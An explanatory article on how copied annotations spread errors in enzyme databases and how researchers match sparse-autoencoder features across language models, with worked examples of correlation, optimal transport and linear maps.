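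Rembeza and Engqvist extrapolated from those 41 proteins to every sequence that lacks the domain, and concluded that at least 78% of the class is misannotated. One weakness is that they did not check whether the proteins had folded properly, and a protein made in a foreign cell may fold badly and appear inactive for that reason. But the missing domain, the low sequence identity and the other activities they found also suggest misannotation. The estimate leaves out the 10 inactive proteins that did have the domain, some of which may be misannotated too.

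By 2019, the share of sequences without the domain had risen to 87%. One group of sequences, whose tested member acts on glycerol-3-phosphate, had grown from 24 to 220 in two and a half years, while the number of sequences with the right domain fell by 11.

A single enzyme class can't give an error rate for the whole database, so Rembeza and Engqvist compared 5.3 million sequences from all of BRENDA's classes with the characterised enzymes of the same class. About 18% had less than 25% identity with the closest characterised enzyme, and a similar share had different domains. The proportion with such low identity was 55% for lipases and 10% for cutinases. These figures suggest possible errors but aren't error rates, because unrelated proteins sometimes evolve the same activity and then correctly share an EC number. *Discovery of Two Novel Oxidases Using a High‐Throughput Activity Screen* (2021)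 reports laboratory tests on 56 purified proteins from a range of oxidase classes. Only eight were active on a substrate of their assigned class, and 46 showed no activity.

The measured error rate depends heavily on the test set. In *CORRIE*, Audit, Levy and colleagues (2007) re-annotated known enzymes by their best BLAST hit, accepting only matches their method rated as certain. They found 90 errors in 59,766 assignments, or 0.15%, but they took the recorded EC numbers as correct and left out the smallest classes. Rembeza and Engqvist questioned whether the recorded numbers were correct, in a class where hardly anyone had tested them.

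### How copying goes wrong

Audit and colleagues distinguish two basic kinds of failure. In the first, which takes several forms, the source protein and the new one have different functions. In the second, they share a function but the source's annotation is wrong.

The NR database listed one bacterial protein as a mandelate racemase, but Schnoes and colleagues found that it did not match that family at all. It scored above the cut-off for fuconate dehydratase, a different family in the same superfamily, and had all the amino acids needed for that family's reaction. Another 11 proteins in NR were extremely similar to it and had the same wrong name.

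Audit and colleagues mention an experiment in which a single mutation turned an enzyme that builds DNA into one that builds RNA efficiently. Their own test produced few errors, most of them between closely related enzyme classes that differed in the molecule they act on or in the details of the reaction.

Sometimes the name of a protein group is used as if it described the function of each member. The protein family database Pfam has a domain called "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", after two of the many kinds of enzyme that contain it. Schnoes and colleagues found this phrase used to annotate individual proteins, with no mention of Pfam. A reader would think the protein performs both functions, but no enzyme in the superfamily does. The researchers did not include these cases in their error rates. A label for a cluster of features could cause the same confusion if someone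 attached it to each feature in the cluster.

The rest of the genome can reveal an overprediction. *A Manual Curation Strategy to Improve Genome Annotation* (2015) describes a protein from a salt-loving microbe annotated as an enzyme for one step in making cobalamin, or vitamin B12. The microbe lacks at least ten other enzymes needed for that part of the process, so the annotation makes little sense. Comparing two sequences can't reveal this, because the evidence is in other genes.

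Another protein in NR matched the family model for o-succinylbenzoate synthase, an enzyme that bacteria use to make vitamin K. The reaction in this family needs an active-site lysine at position 166, but the protein has a histidine there, a difference that would barely change an overall similarity score. Schnoes and colleagues classed the protein as misannotated, and other researchers had concluded that it probably has an unidentified function.

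Checking for the necessary amino acids is a good but imperfect test. Among the 24 proteins with the usual domain in Rembeza and Engqvist's experiment, 8 of the 10 inactive ones lacked at least one of seven amino acids known to matter, but so did 2 of the 14 active ones.

A copied annotation can be wrong when two proteins are similar in only one part. Jones and colleagues cite proteins that databases listed as IMP dehydrogenase, an enzyme involved in making the building blocks of DNA. Some had the CBS domains that often accompany this enzyme but lacked its catalytic domain. The mistake began with one name inferred from sequence similarity and spread to several major databases.

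The shared part can also be uninformative about function. In *More Than 1,001 Problems with Protein Domain Databases*, Wong, Maurer-Stroh and Eisenhaber (2010) describe trying to find the function of Alt a 1, a fungal protein. A search gave a seemingly significant match to a family of bacterial proteins that bind dissolved molecules outside the cell, but Alt a 1 and that family shared only a signal peptide, a short stretch at the start of a protein that directs the cell to export it. Signal peptides all contain a run of water-avoiding amino acids, so they resemble one another whether or not the proteins are related. The same is true of the segments that anchor proteins in membranes.

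Wong and colleagues found such segments in more than 1,000 of the 10,340 family models then in Pfam. They judged that in one large database, 2.1% to 13.6% of recorded matches to a set of these models were unjustified.

This failure also matters when matching features across model families, where common descent can't explain a resemblance either. Two features might look alike only because both are active on very common words.

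**A wrong source entry.** Swiss-Prot listed a glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that helps cells process nitrogen, as a type that can use either of two helper molecules. Levy and colleagues' method classified it as a type that uses only one. They traced the error to a very similar protein that Swiss-Prot listed as using only one, although the publication behind that entry showed that it could use either. Once they corrected the entry, their method classified the first protein correctly.

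Rembeza and Engqvist suspect that much of the misannotation in EC 1.1.3.15 also began with a few bad records. The researchers who discovered L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenase mistook it for an oxidase, so it received an EC number in the wrong class, and that number may then have been copied to similar proteins. This explanation is plausible, though Rembeza and Engqvist call it speculation.

Hand curation doesn't rule out such errors. Schnoes and colleagues found a soybean protein that both NR and Swiss-Prot listed as glyoxalase I, which helps cells dispose of a toxic by-product of metabolism. An experiment published in 2000 had shown that it was a different enzyme, a glutathione transferase. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions a misannotation from the 1990s whose effects lasted over 20 years. According to Dai, Xu and colleagues (2020),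 in *Non‐homology‐based prediction of gene functions in maize (Zea mays ssp. mays)*, such errors persist partly because databases often don't record where a copied annotation came from, so nobody can withdraw the copies when the original turns out to be wrong. Researchers have also built mathematical models of how such errors spread.

### Do newer methods repeat the old errors?

Many newer programs predict a protein's function with a neural network trained on millions of annotated sequences, instead of copying the annotation from a particular protein. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepECtransformer, a network trained on 22 million enzymes from TrEMBL. TrEMBL's annotations are largely automatic, so the training data probably included many of the errors described above.

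The network did correct some of them. UniProt listed an algal protein as a lactate dehydrogenase, the network predicted malate dehydrogenase, and a laboratory test confirmed the prediction. Kim and colleagues then applied the network to *E. coli* proteins of unknown function. It predicted EC numbers for 464 of them. The team tested three in the laboratory and reported that all three had the predicted activity.

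de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, went through 453 of the predictions one by one, comparing them with databases, publications and the rest of the *E. coli* genome.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already listed the function | 136 |
| Correct, but less precise than the existing annotation | 27 |
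| Correct, and supported by publications that UniProt had missed | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Wrong: a function that belongs to a paralog | 42 |
| Wrong: contradicted by other evidence | 77 |
| Wrong: an EC number repeated across many proteins | 126 |

166 predictions (37%) were correct and 245 (54%) were wrong. Even the 37% overstates how well the network predicts new functions, because UniProt had the identical EC number for 121 of the 136 known functions, and in most of these cases had it before Kim and colleagues put together their training data.

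The paralog errors are of a familiar kind. For example, one protein belongs to a superfamily of enzymes that attach phosphate to sugars, and the network predicted that it acts on a sugar that another *E. coli* enzyme is known to handle. Only the last of the four parts of the EC number was wrong. The network also could not check its predictions against the rest of the organism's biology. It identified one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce.

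The repeated numbers are a different sort of error. The network labelled 12 of the proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor. None of them resembles a histidine kinase, and eight have other experimentally established functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suggest that when a sequence contains nothing informative to the network, it predicts labels that were frequent in its training data. They found some support for this when they estimated how much each amino acid contributed to a prediction. In correct predictions a few positions stood out, often ones known to matter for the reaction, while in wrong predictions hardly any did. A BLAST search that found no similar histidine kinase would have had no such label to copy.

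The review also cast doubt on one of the three laboratory confirmations. The protein YciO does carry out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, the *E. coli* enzyme known for that reaction. Experiments in living cells indicate that YciO does not perform TsaC's function. Similarly, when interpretability researchers force a feature to be active and see what the model writes, the effect may differ from what the feature normally does.

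54% is not a fair estimate of the network's general error rate. Biologists had failed to explain these proteins after decades of work on *E. coli*, and the reviewers did not have a separate experiment contradicting each of the 126 repeated labels. However, biologists most need predictions for unexplained proteins like these.

Annotation methods look more accurate on standard benchmarks, which commonly report an F1 score, a combination of precision and recall with a maximum of 1. Kim and colleagues measured 0.81 or 0.96 for their network on entries held back from training, depending on how they averaged over the EC numbers. *EC-Bench* (Davoudi, Henry and colleagues, 2026) reported at most 0.43 for the same network on a deliberately difficult set of 149 bacterial proteins with functions determined by experiment. *A Two-Stage ESM-Based Machine Learning Pipeline* (Hua and Grimaud, 2026) reported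 0.90 for complete EC numbers on 25,778 proteins, for a method built on a language model trained on protein sequences.

Davoudi and colleagues compared ten methods and found that BLAST still had the highest precision on their main test set. When they removed training sequences similar to the test proteins, BLAST's precision for complete EC numbers fell from 0.61 to 0.53, while the best language model's fell only from 0.51 to 0.49. They caution that almost all existing annotations came from sequence similarity, which favours BLAST. A network that reproduced the database's mistakes would also get credit for them.

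A fairer test of a new method is whether it avoids an error that experiments have exposed. Ayres, Munsamy and colleagues (2025) ran this test on EC 1.1.3.15 in *Annotating the microbial dark matter with HiFi-NN*. Their method uses the output of a language model to compare proteins, then copies the annotation from the nearest ones. It left the suspect EC number off 86% of the 2017 sequences and 90% of the 2019 ones, close to the 78% and 87% that Rembeza and Engqvist had inferred to be wrong.

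Finding the right replacement is harder. HiFi-NN labelled 684 sequences as L-2-hydroxyglutarate dehydrogenases. HAMAP, which uses family models and rules written by experts, labelled 685, but some of these had acted on glycerol-3-phosphate in Rembeza and Engqvist's experiments. EggNOG, which relies on groups of orthologs, labelled only two. For D-lactate dehydrogenase, the counts were 378 for HiFi-NN, none for HAMAP and 69 for eggNOG. Ayres and colleagues did not test in the laboratory which of these labels are right.

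## How is a feature's counterpart in another model found?

Biologists can compare a gene's sequence directly with that of any other gene, but features have no equivalent of a sequence. Researchers can identify a feature by its number in a dictionary, its direction, or the texts on which it is active, and only the texts carry over easily to another model.

### Why numbers and directions don't carry over

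A feature's number is its position in the dictionary, and training puts the entries in an arbitrary order. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, call this the permutation problem. The two models' dictionaries may also differ in size, and some features may have no counterpart.

Directions are no easier to compare. A direction in Pythia-70M is a list of 512 numbers and one in Pythia-160M is a list of 768, so we can't compare them entry by entry. This doesn't work for two models of the same width either, because their axes are arbitrary. The layers of a language model read from the residual stream and write to it through matrices of weights. If we rotated the whole stream and adjusted every matrix to compensate, the stream's activations would change but the model's output would not. Two training runs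 are therefore unlikely to arrive at the same rotation.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different random starting points. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another copy's activations less accurately than guessing their average every time. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of activations, the SAE worked almost as well as it did on its own model. But McCann also found that the directions in the two copies' SAE dictionaries matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine above 0.9. If the axes differed by a random rotation, as McCann concludes, we would expect best cosines of only about 0.2. The SAE's failure before the rotation and success after it are good evidence that axes differ between training runs, but the high cosines are hard to reconcile with a completely random rotation.

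### Lining up the texts

Most methods begin by running the same texts through both models, which gives them a common basis for comparison. However, models from different families usually use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, so their activations don't line up one to one. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only models that share a tokenizer.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) aligns the tokens of two different tokenizers. Suppose one model treats "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure first compares "1989" with "198". Because they differ, it adds the next token on the side with the shorter text. Both sides now read "1989", so the procedure groups these tokens into one window and moves on. It keeps only the activations at the last token of each window,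 in the hope that they capture the meaning of the whole window. It would miss a feature that is active on "198" but not on the "9" after it.

This works on nearly all ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken fully aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model. Most of the failures were chat texts with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four models at once. In 93% of their windows, every model had a single token. Nine of about 11,500 passages failed, seven because of words in Khmer, Hebrew or Lao and two because of very long numbers. Because failures are concentrated in certain kinds of text, a feature for emoji or Khmer script would have fewer aligned examples than expected from its frequency.

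A cruder solution ignores token positions. Puri and colleagues split their data into sentences of about 30 tokens and record only each feature's highest activation in each sentence. This is called max-pooling, and it works with any pair of tokenizers, but two features can look alike because they are active on different words, such as "bishop" and "checkmate", in the same sentences.

### Correlating activations

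With the texts aligned, the simplest way to compare two features is to correlate their activations. If uᵢ is the source feature's activation at position i, vᵢ is the target feature's, and ū and v̄ are their averages, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √( Σ (uᵢ − ū)² × Σ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

where each sum runs over all positions. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies this to Pythia and Mamba, two models with different architectures. For each feature in a Pythia SAE, it computes the correlation with every feature in the Mamba SAEs over a million tokens and keeps the highest.

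The method requires an SAE for each model and assumes that two features are the same if they are active on the same texts. The models can differ in width, axes and the scale of their activations.

In this example with invented numbers, the source model has features labelled "legal terms", "apostrophes" and "numbers", and the target model has three unlabelled features. The table gives each feature's highest activation in each of five short texts.

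| Text | Legal terms | Apostrophes | Numbers | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The court upheld the verdict. | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| We took Anna's car. | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The dog's bowl is empty. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| They don't eat fish. | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| The contract covers 12 chairs. | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Take "apostrophes" and Target 1, whose averages are 2 and 1.4. Subtracting the averages gives (−2, 2, 1, 1, −2) and (−1.4, 2.6, 1.6, −1.4, −1.4). Multiplying these in pairs and adding up the results gives 11. The sums of squares are 14 and 15.2, so r = 11 / √(14 × 15.2) = 0.75. The other pairs work the same way:

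| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | −0.40 | **0.99** | −0.25 |
| Apostrophes | **0.75** | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| Numbers | −0.40 | −0.11 | −0.25 |

Each number in bold is the highest in both its row and its column, so it marks a mutual best match. Genomics uses the same rule, called reciprocal best hits. The rule pairs "legal terms" with Target 2 and "apostrophes" with Target 1. The "numbers" feature correlates negatively with every target, so it has no counterpart.

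Target 3 is also left over, although it has a relative in the source model. Its activations and those of Target 1 add up to 0, 4, 3, 3, 0, which are the activations of the source feature "apostrophes". The target model has split that feature in two, one for possessives and one for words like "don't". If we copied labels between mutual best matches, Target 1 would get a label that is too broad and Target 3 would get none.

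### How high should a correlation be?

Real comparisons need far more than five texts, because a few points can correlate highly by chance. Even with many texts, the best of 30,000 candidates will have a higher correlation than a typical one simply because so many were compared. BLAST's E-value accounts for the size of the database, but the highest correlation alone doesn't account for the number of candidates.

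Researchers therefore measure the correlation they would get without a real match. When Ognev and colleagues matched raw residual stream entries across four models from different families, without SAEs, the median best correlation was 0.14. For the features of separately trained SAEs, it was 0.45. Two SAEs trained on the same Qwen3 model from different random starts reached 0.77. This last figure comes from a single pair of SAEs, but it suggests that even a perfect method wouldn't find correlations close to 1 for most features, because SAE training varies.

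Some high correlations are uninformative. Lan and colleagues found many pairs of features that were most active on punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They removed these pairs and, of the rest, kept only those whose features shared at least one word among their five most activating tokens. This makes the remaining matches more believable, but the reported similarity applies only to the features that passed the filter.

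### Pairing whole dictionaries

Choosing the best match for each feature separately can give several source features the same counterpart. One-to-one assignment rules this out. It gives every source feature a different target feature, π(j), and chooses the pairing that maximises the total

Σ r(j, π(j))

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds this maximum. In the example, the best total is 0.99 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.49, and it pairs "numbers" with Target 3. Copying the labels would put "numbers" on a feature for "don't". The method assumes that every feature has exactly one partner, so it needs a minimum correlation to reject such pairs. A minimum would not help with split features, since at most one of the two parts can be paired with the original.

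Optimal transport relaxes the one-to-one rule. It gives every feature a weight and works out the cheapest way to move the source features' weight onto the target features. If P(j,k) is the weight that goes from source feature j to target feature k, and c(j,k) is the cost of moving one unit, it minimises

Σ P(j,k) × c(j,k)

No P(j,k) can be negative, all of each source feature's weight must be distributed among the target features, and each target feature must receive exactly its own weight. One feature can therefore be matched to several in the other model.

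The choice of weights matters. If all features weigh the same and the dictionaries are equally large, one-to-one assignment is already a cheapest plan. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, weight each feature by its energy, which is its average squared activation as a share of the dictionary's total. Their cost is

c = 2 × (1 − ρ), with ρ = Σ uᵢvᵢ / √( Σ uᵢ² × Σ vᵢ² )

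Here ρ is like the Pearson correlation, but without subtracting the averages. Activations are never negative, so ρ lies between 0 and 1 and the cost between 0 and 2.

In the example, the squared activations add up to 25 for "legal terms", 34 for "apostrophes" and 25 for "numbers". For the three target features they are 25, 50 and 9, so both sides total 84. The lowest-cost plan sends 25 of the 34 units of "apostrophes" (74%) to Target 1 and the other 9 (26%) to Target 3, a split that the mutual best matches missed. "Legal terms" goes to Target 2 at a cost of 0.02 per unit. "Numbers" also goes to Target 2, at a cost of 1.72 per unit, because the plan has to assign all of its weight. The high cost is the only sign that this isn't a real match, so anyone copying labels from a transport plan needs to check the costs as well as the shares.

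Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, use optimal transport to measure the distance between two individual features. For each feature, they take the tokens that activate it most, weighted by activation strength. They look up the model's activations at those tokens in a single reference layer, which turns each feature into a weighted cloud of points. The distance between two features is the least movement needed to turn one cloud into the other, and a feature's match is the one with the nearest cloud.

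This method has an advantage over correlation because it can match features that are active on different tokens, as long as the reference layer represents those tokens similarly. A feature for "Tuesday" and a feature for "Wednesday" could be measured as similar even though they are never active together. This helps when grouping related features but is a risk when copying specific labels. Cao and colleagues compared different layers of one model, where the tokens match automatically. Comparing model families would also require the token alignment described above.

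### Comparing directions

The methods so far rely on activations. Within one model, researchers often compare directions instead, using the cosine of the angle between two dictionary entries d and d′:

cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ × ‖d′‖)

where ‖d‖ is the length of d. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Calculating it takes no texts at all, only the two dictionaries. But it assumes that both dictionaries describe the same space. That holds for two SAEs trained at the same point in one model, and it may roughly hold for a base model and its chat-tuned version. Cao and colleagues argue that it already becomes unreliable between distant layers of a single model, because the SAEs there have learned to reconstruct different kinds of activations.

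For two separate models, we first need a map from one space to the other. Let X be a table of the source model's activations, with one row for each aligned position or text, and let Y be the same table for the target model. Three common ways to fit a map are:

| Method | What it minimises | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | ‖Y − XW‖² | W = (XᵀX)⁻¹ XᵀY |
| Ridge regression | ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖² | W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY |
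| Orthogonal Procrustes | ‖Y − XR‖², where R can only rotate or reflect | R = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ |

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix, ᵀ swaps its rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. Procrustes drops the stretch, and the solution given for it applies when both models have the same width.

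Least squares allows any linear map, including ones that stretch some directions and shrink others. With many columns and too few texts, it can fit chance patterns in the data. Ridge regression discourages this by penalising large entries in W, more strongly as λ increases. Procrustes is the strictest method because it preserves all lengths and angles, so it assumes that the two spaces have the same shape and differ only in orientation.

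Given a map W, we can convert a source direction d to dW and look for the target feature with the highest cosine similarity to dW. For example, suppose the two models have two-dimensional spaces whose axes differ by a 90-degree rotation, so that a feature along (1, 0) in the source lies along (0, 1) in the target. The cosine between these two directions is 0 before the map is applied and 1 after.

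Whether one map can connect two whole models depends on how similar the models are. McCann's rotation was almost enough to connect copies of the same small model. Ognev and colleagues fitted ridge maps between models from different families, using 1.7 million positions. On average, the maps accounted for 61% of the variance in the target model's activations. A linear map therefore captures much of what such models share, but it will misplace a feature that lies mostly in the other 39%.

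Puri and colleagues compared several ways to map a target model's activations to the labelled features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They trained no SAE for the target model, so a feature's counterpart is a direction in the target's activations. To test a map, they translated 100 labelled features into directions in the target model and checked whether the texts that scored highest on each direction were the ones that activated the original feature. They measured this with average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was about 0.05 for a random one.

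For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Procrustes scored 0.49, tables of covariances or correlations 0.23 to 0.24, and least squares 0.17. Procrustes also scored highest in the other models tested. It did better with max-pooling than with averaging over each text, which lowered its score in the Llama layer to 0.44, whereas the covariance and correlation methods did slightly better with averaging.

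The score for Procrustes rose from 0.21 with 1,000 texts to 0.49 with 500,000, and had nearly levelled off by 100,000. Least squares peaked at 0.32 with 50,000 texts and then got worse. More data normally helps a regression, so something other than a shortage of texts must be hurting it. Puri and colleagues did not test ridge regression, which might have helped. They also describe scaling every text's activations to the same length only for Procrustes, so the restriction to rotations may not fully explain its lead.

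A map gives a result for every feature, even those the target model doesn't have, so someone still has to check whether the result is a real counterpart. The same is true of one-to-one assignment, which can pair features that don't correspond.

### What counts as the same feature?

These methods can disagree because they test for different things. Suvorikova and colleagues define three kinds of similarity between SAE features:

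- Decoder similarity is the cosine between their directions.
- Activation similarity is the ρ defined above, which measures how far they are active on the same texts and in the same proportions.
- Causal similarity compares their effects. For every text, we remove one feature's contribution from the activations and record how the model's output scores change, then do the same for the other feature. The similarity is high if the two sets of changes point the same way.

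Decoder similarity and activation similarity are provably independent of each other. Suppose a model represents a property's intensity as distance along one direction. One SAE feature could cover the weak cases and another the strong ones. Their decoder directions are the same, so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are never active together, so their activation similarity is 0. Now suppose two properties always occur together and to the same degree, but the model stores them in directions at right angles. The features for these properties could have an activation similarity of 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.

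Causal similarity can differ from both. Some directions strongly affect a model's later layers, while others have no effect. Suppose two features have the directions u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v have length 1 and are at right angles. Their cosine is 0.98, so almost any matching procedure based on directions would pair them. But if only v affects the later layers, removing one feature and removing the other have opposite effects on the output. Conversely, two features at right angles can have identical effects if the later layers respond to both directions in the same way.

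When the later layers are approximately linear, the three are related by

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of the directions after the later layers have transformed them

Two features that are rarely active on the same texts have low causal similarity, even if each would change the output in the same way when active. Suvorikova and colleagues constructed these cases to show what is possible, and their proofs don't establish how often real features behave like this.

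Their definition leaves out a fourth kind of similarity, agreement between the labels, which is what we want when we copy labels. The best guide to it among the other three depends on the label. "Legal terms and court case references" describes the texts that activate a feature, so activation similarity is the obvious test. A label like "makes the model produce words related to reputation" describes an effect, so a high correlation on shared texts would be weak evidence. Causal similarity is also harder to measure between families, because models with different tokenizers score different sets of possible next tokens.

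### Degrees of sameness

Suvorikova and colleagues propose reporting how much of each feature's weight goes to the other in the transport plan, instead of deciding whether the two features are the same. Their experiments compare SAEs trained on the same model with different random starts. In TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, two SAEs each had a feature for words like "mom", "dad" and "my". In the plan, 98.75% of one feature's weight went to the other, but this made up only 54.76% of the receiving feature's weight. A rule for copying labels could set a minimum share in both directions, much as biologists handle a similar problem by requiring a BLAST alignment to cover at least half of both proteins.

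The shares depend on the texts. For the SAEs of TinyStories-1M, the average transport cost was 2.6% higher on stories about family than on stories about animals. That difference was statistically clear, but with ten SAEs for each of three larger models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the confidence intervals for the difference all included zero. Two features that match well on web pages might still not match on medical records or computer code, so it is safer to test a match on the kind of text where someone will use the label.

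In the same three larger models, weak features tended to match worst. The strongest features, which together had half of the total energy, accounted for 16 to 29% of the transport cost, while the weakest, with only a tenth of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40%. A feature has little energy if it is rarely or only slightly active. A feature for an unusual and possibly dangerous topic could easily be among the weakest, which would make its label harder to copy reliably.

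## Do separately trained models contain the same features?

Every matching method assumes that the target model has counterparts to the source model's features. In genomics, common descent makes counterparts likely. It also makes them likely when developers create a chat or coding model by fine-tuning a base model (training it further on a smaller set of examples). Models from different families share no weights, so if two of them both have a feature for legal terms, it is probably because both learned to predict text with many legal terms.

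When similar demands produce a likeness separately in two species, biologists call it an analogy rather than a homology. According to *From Genes to Behavior*, an article about zebrafish research, people who study human disease in zebrafish want homology because it implies that the underlying mechanisms are similar too. Analogy doesn't imply this, because two species can solve the same task through different mechanisms, as *Neuroscience needs evolution* points out. Two language models that complete a sentence in the same way might likewise use different features.

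To copy a label, though, we only need the two features to be alike, whatever the reason. In *Computational strategies for cross-species knowledge transfer and translational biomedicine*, Yuan, Mancuso and colleagues (2024) coined the term "agnology" for functional equivalence between genes, or other biological components, in different species, regardless of their evolutionary origin. A feature's counterpart in another model family would be an agnolog.

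Biologists can look for agnologs by checking whether two genes interact with similar sets of other genes. Some programs use each species' interaction network to assign its genes positions in a space, then align the two species' spaces, much as interpretability researchers fit a map between two models' activations. But according to Yuan and colleagues, these programs align the spaces using known orthologs, so they still depend on descent. Researchers comparing model families have to rely on shared texts instead.

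*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses the term "convergent learning" for the tendency of networks with different random starting weights to develop functionally similar features. This tendency is well documented, but transferring labels depends on how many features converge and which ones.

### Features inherited through fine-tuning

Fine-tuned models should be the easy case. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a fresh copy of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on each of four tasks. Three tasks had 2,000 training examples each and the fourth had 50. Chopra ran held-out examples of each task through the model before and after tuning, and passed the activations through SAEs that Google trained on the original model. The table gives the cosine similarity between the results before and after tuning.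 The model has 26 layers, and the SAEs here have about 262,000 features.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations, layer 22 | SAE features, layer 7 | SAE features, layer 13 | SAE features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
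| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

The raw activations barely seem to change, while the features change a good deal, especially in the late layer. One reason is that two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.96 are still 0.28 apart. These SAEs also set a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can switch features on or off.

A low similarity doesn't prove that the old labels are wrong. If tuning makes a model refuse more requests, its refusal features will be active on more texts, and their labels may still be true. Chopra also measured the change on texts from the tuning task, where we would expect it to be largest. But some of the disrupted features had nothing to do with the task, and those are harder to explain by the model using its old features more often. Chopra looked up the disrupted features' existing labels to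 find out what the tuning had changed. Chopra therefore assumed that the labels still applied, which someone copying them would need to test.

This result comes from one small model, and other kinds of tuning may do more or less damage. Still, it suggests that labels from late layers need rechecking even when one model is tuned directly from the other.

### Similar arrangements in related models

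Lan and colleagues compared separately trained models. They hypothesized that the features in two models' SAEs have a similar arrangement, though they did not expect the features to be exactly the same. For example, if "king" and "queen" are close together in one model's dictionary, their counterparts should be close together in the other's.

After pairing features by activation correlation, they compared how the decoder directions were arranged in two ways. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the features in one dictionary, does the same for their counterparts, and correlates the two lists. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) requires a less exact match. It reduces each dictionary to its main dimensions, finds the combinations of dimensions that correlate best between the two, and averages those correlations.

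For a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same features. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairings. Both scores were far above the random baseline, but the low RSA score means the distances between features agreed only weakly.

Features matched better for some topics than for others. Between the two smallest Pythia models, 24 features for emotions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs. Between Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, 21 features for countries had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.17 for random pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Middle layers were generally the most similar, and the first layer of each model was not significantly similar to any layer of the other.

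These scores apply to a selected minority of features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs whose features were mainly active on punctuation or had no top word in common, and pairs in which several features had the same counterpart. This usually left about 20% of the pairs, with a range of 10 to 30%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, it left only 7%, with an SVCCA score of 0.3, although the two SAEs differed in size and type.

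The true share of features that two models have in common could be higher or lower than 20%. The filters remove some genuine pairs, such as the comma features that both models presumably have, and some of the remaining pairs may be wrong. The samples were also small, at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens. A feature active on 0.2% of tokens would appear only about 45 times in 22,500 tokens, which is little data for estimating a correlation.

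The bigger limitation for our purposes is that each main comparison was within one model family (Pythia with Pythia, Gemma with Gemma, Llama with Llama). Models in the same family share a developer, a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so the results support copying labels within a family more than between families.

### Do models become more alike as they improve?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as neural networks become larger and more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network was trained only on images and another only on text. If this is right, similarities between model families would come from convergence rather than common ancestry.

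The main evidence comes from comparing neighbours. Suppose we have n images with captions. We give the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list the k nearest neighbours of each item i in both, A(i) and B(i). The overlap is

(1/n) × Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours that the two models have in common. Two unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, or 1% with k = 10 and n = 1,001. Researchers have also used global measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compare the similarities among all the items at once.

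Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike for reasons unrelated to convergence. One reason is width, because the CKA score of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the length of their activation lists and n is the number of inputs. Another is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two 12-layer models provide 144 pairs and two 48-layer models provide 2,304, so the best score by chance will tend to be higher for the deeper models.

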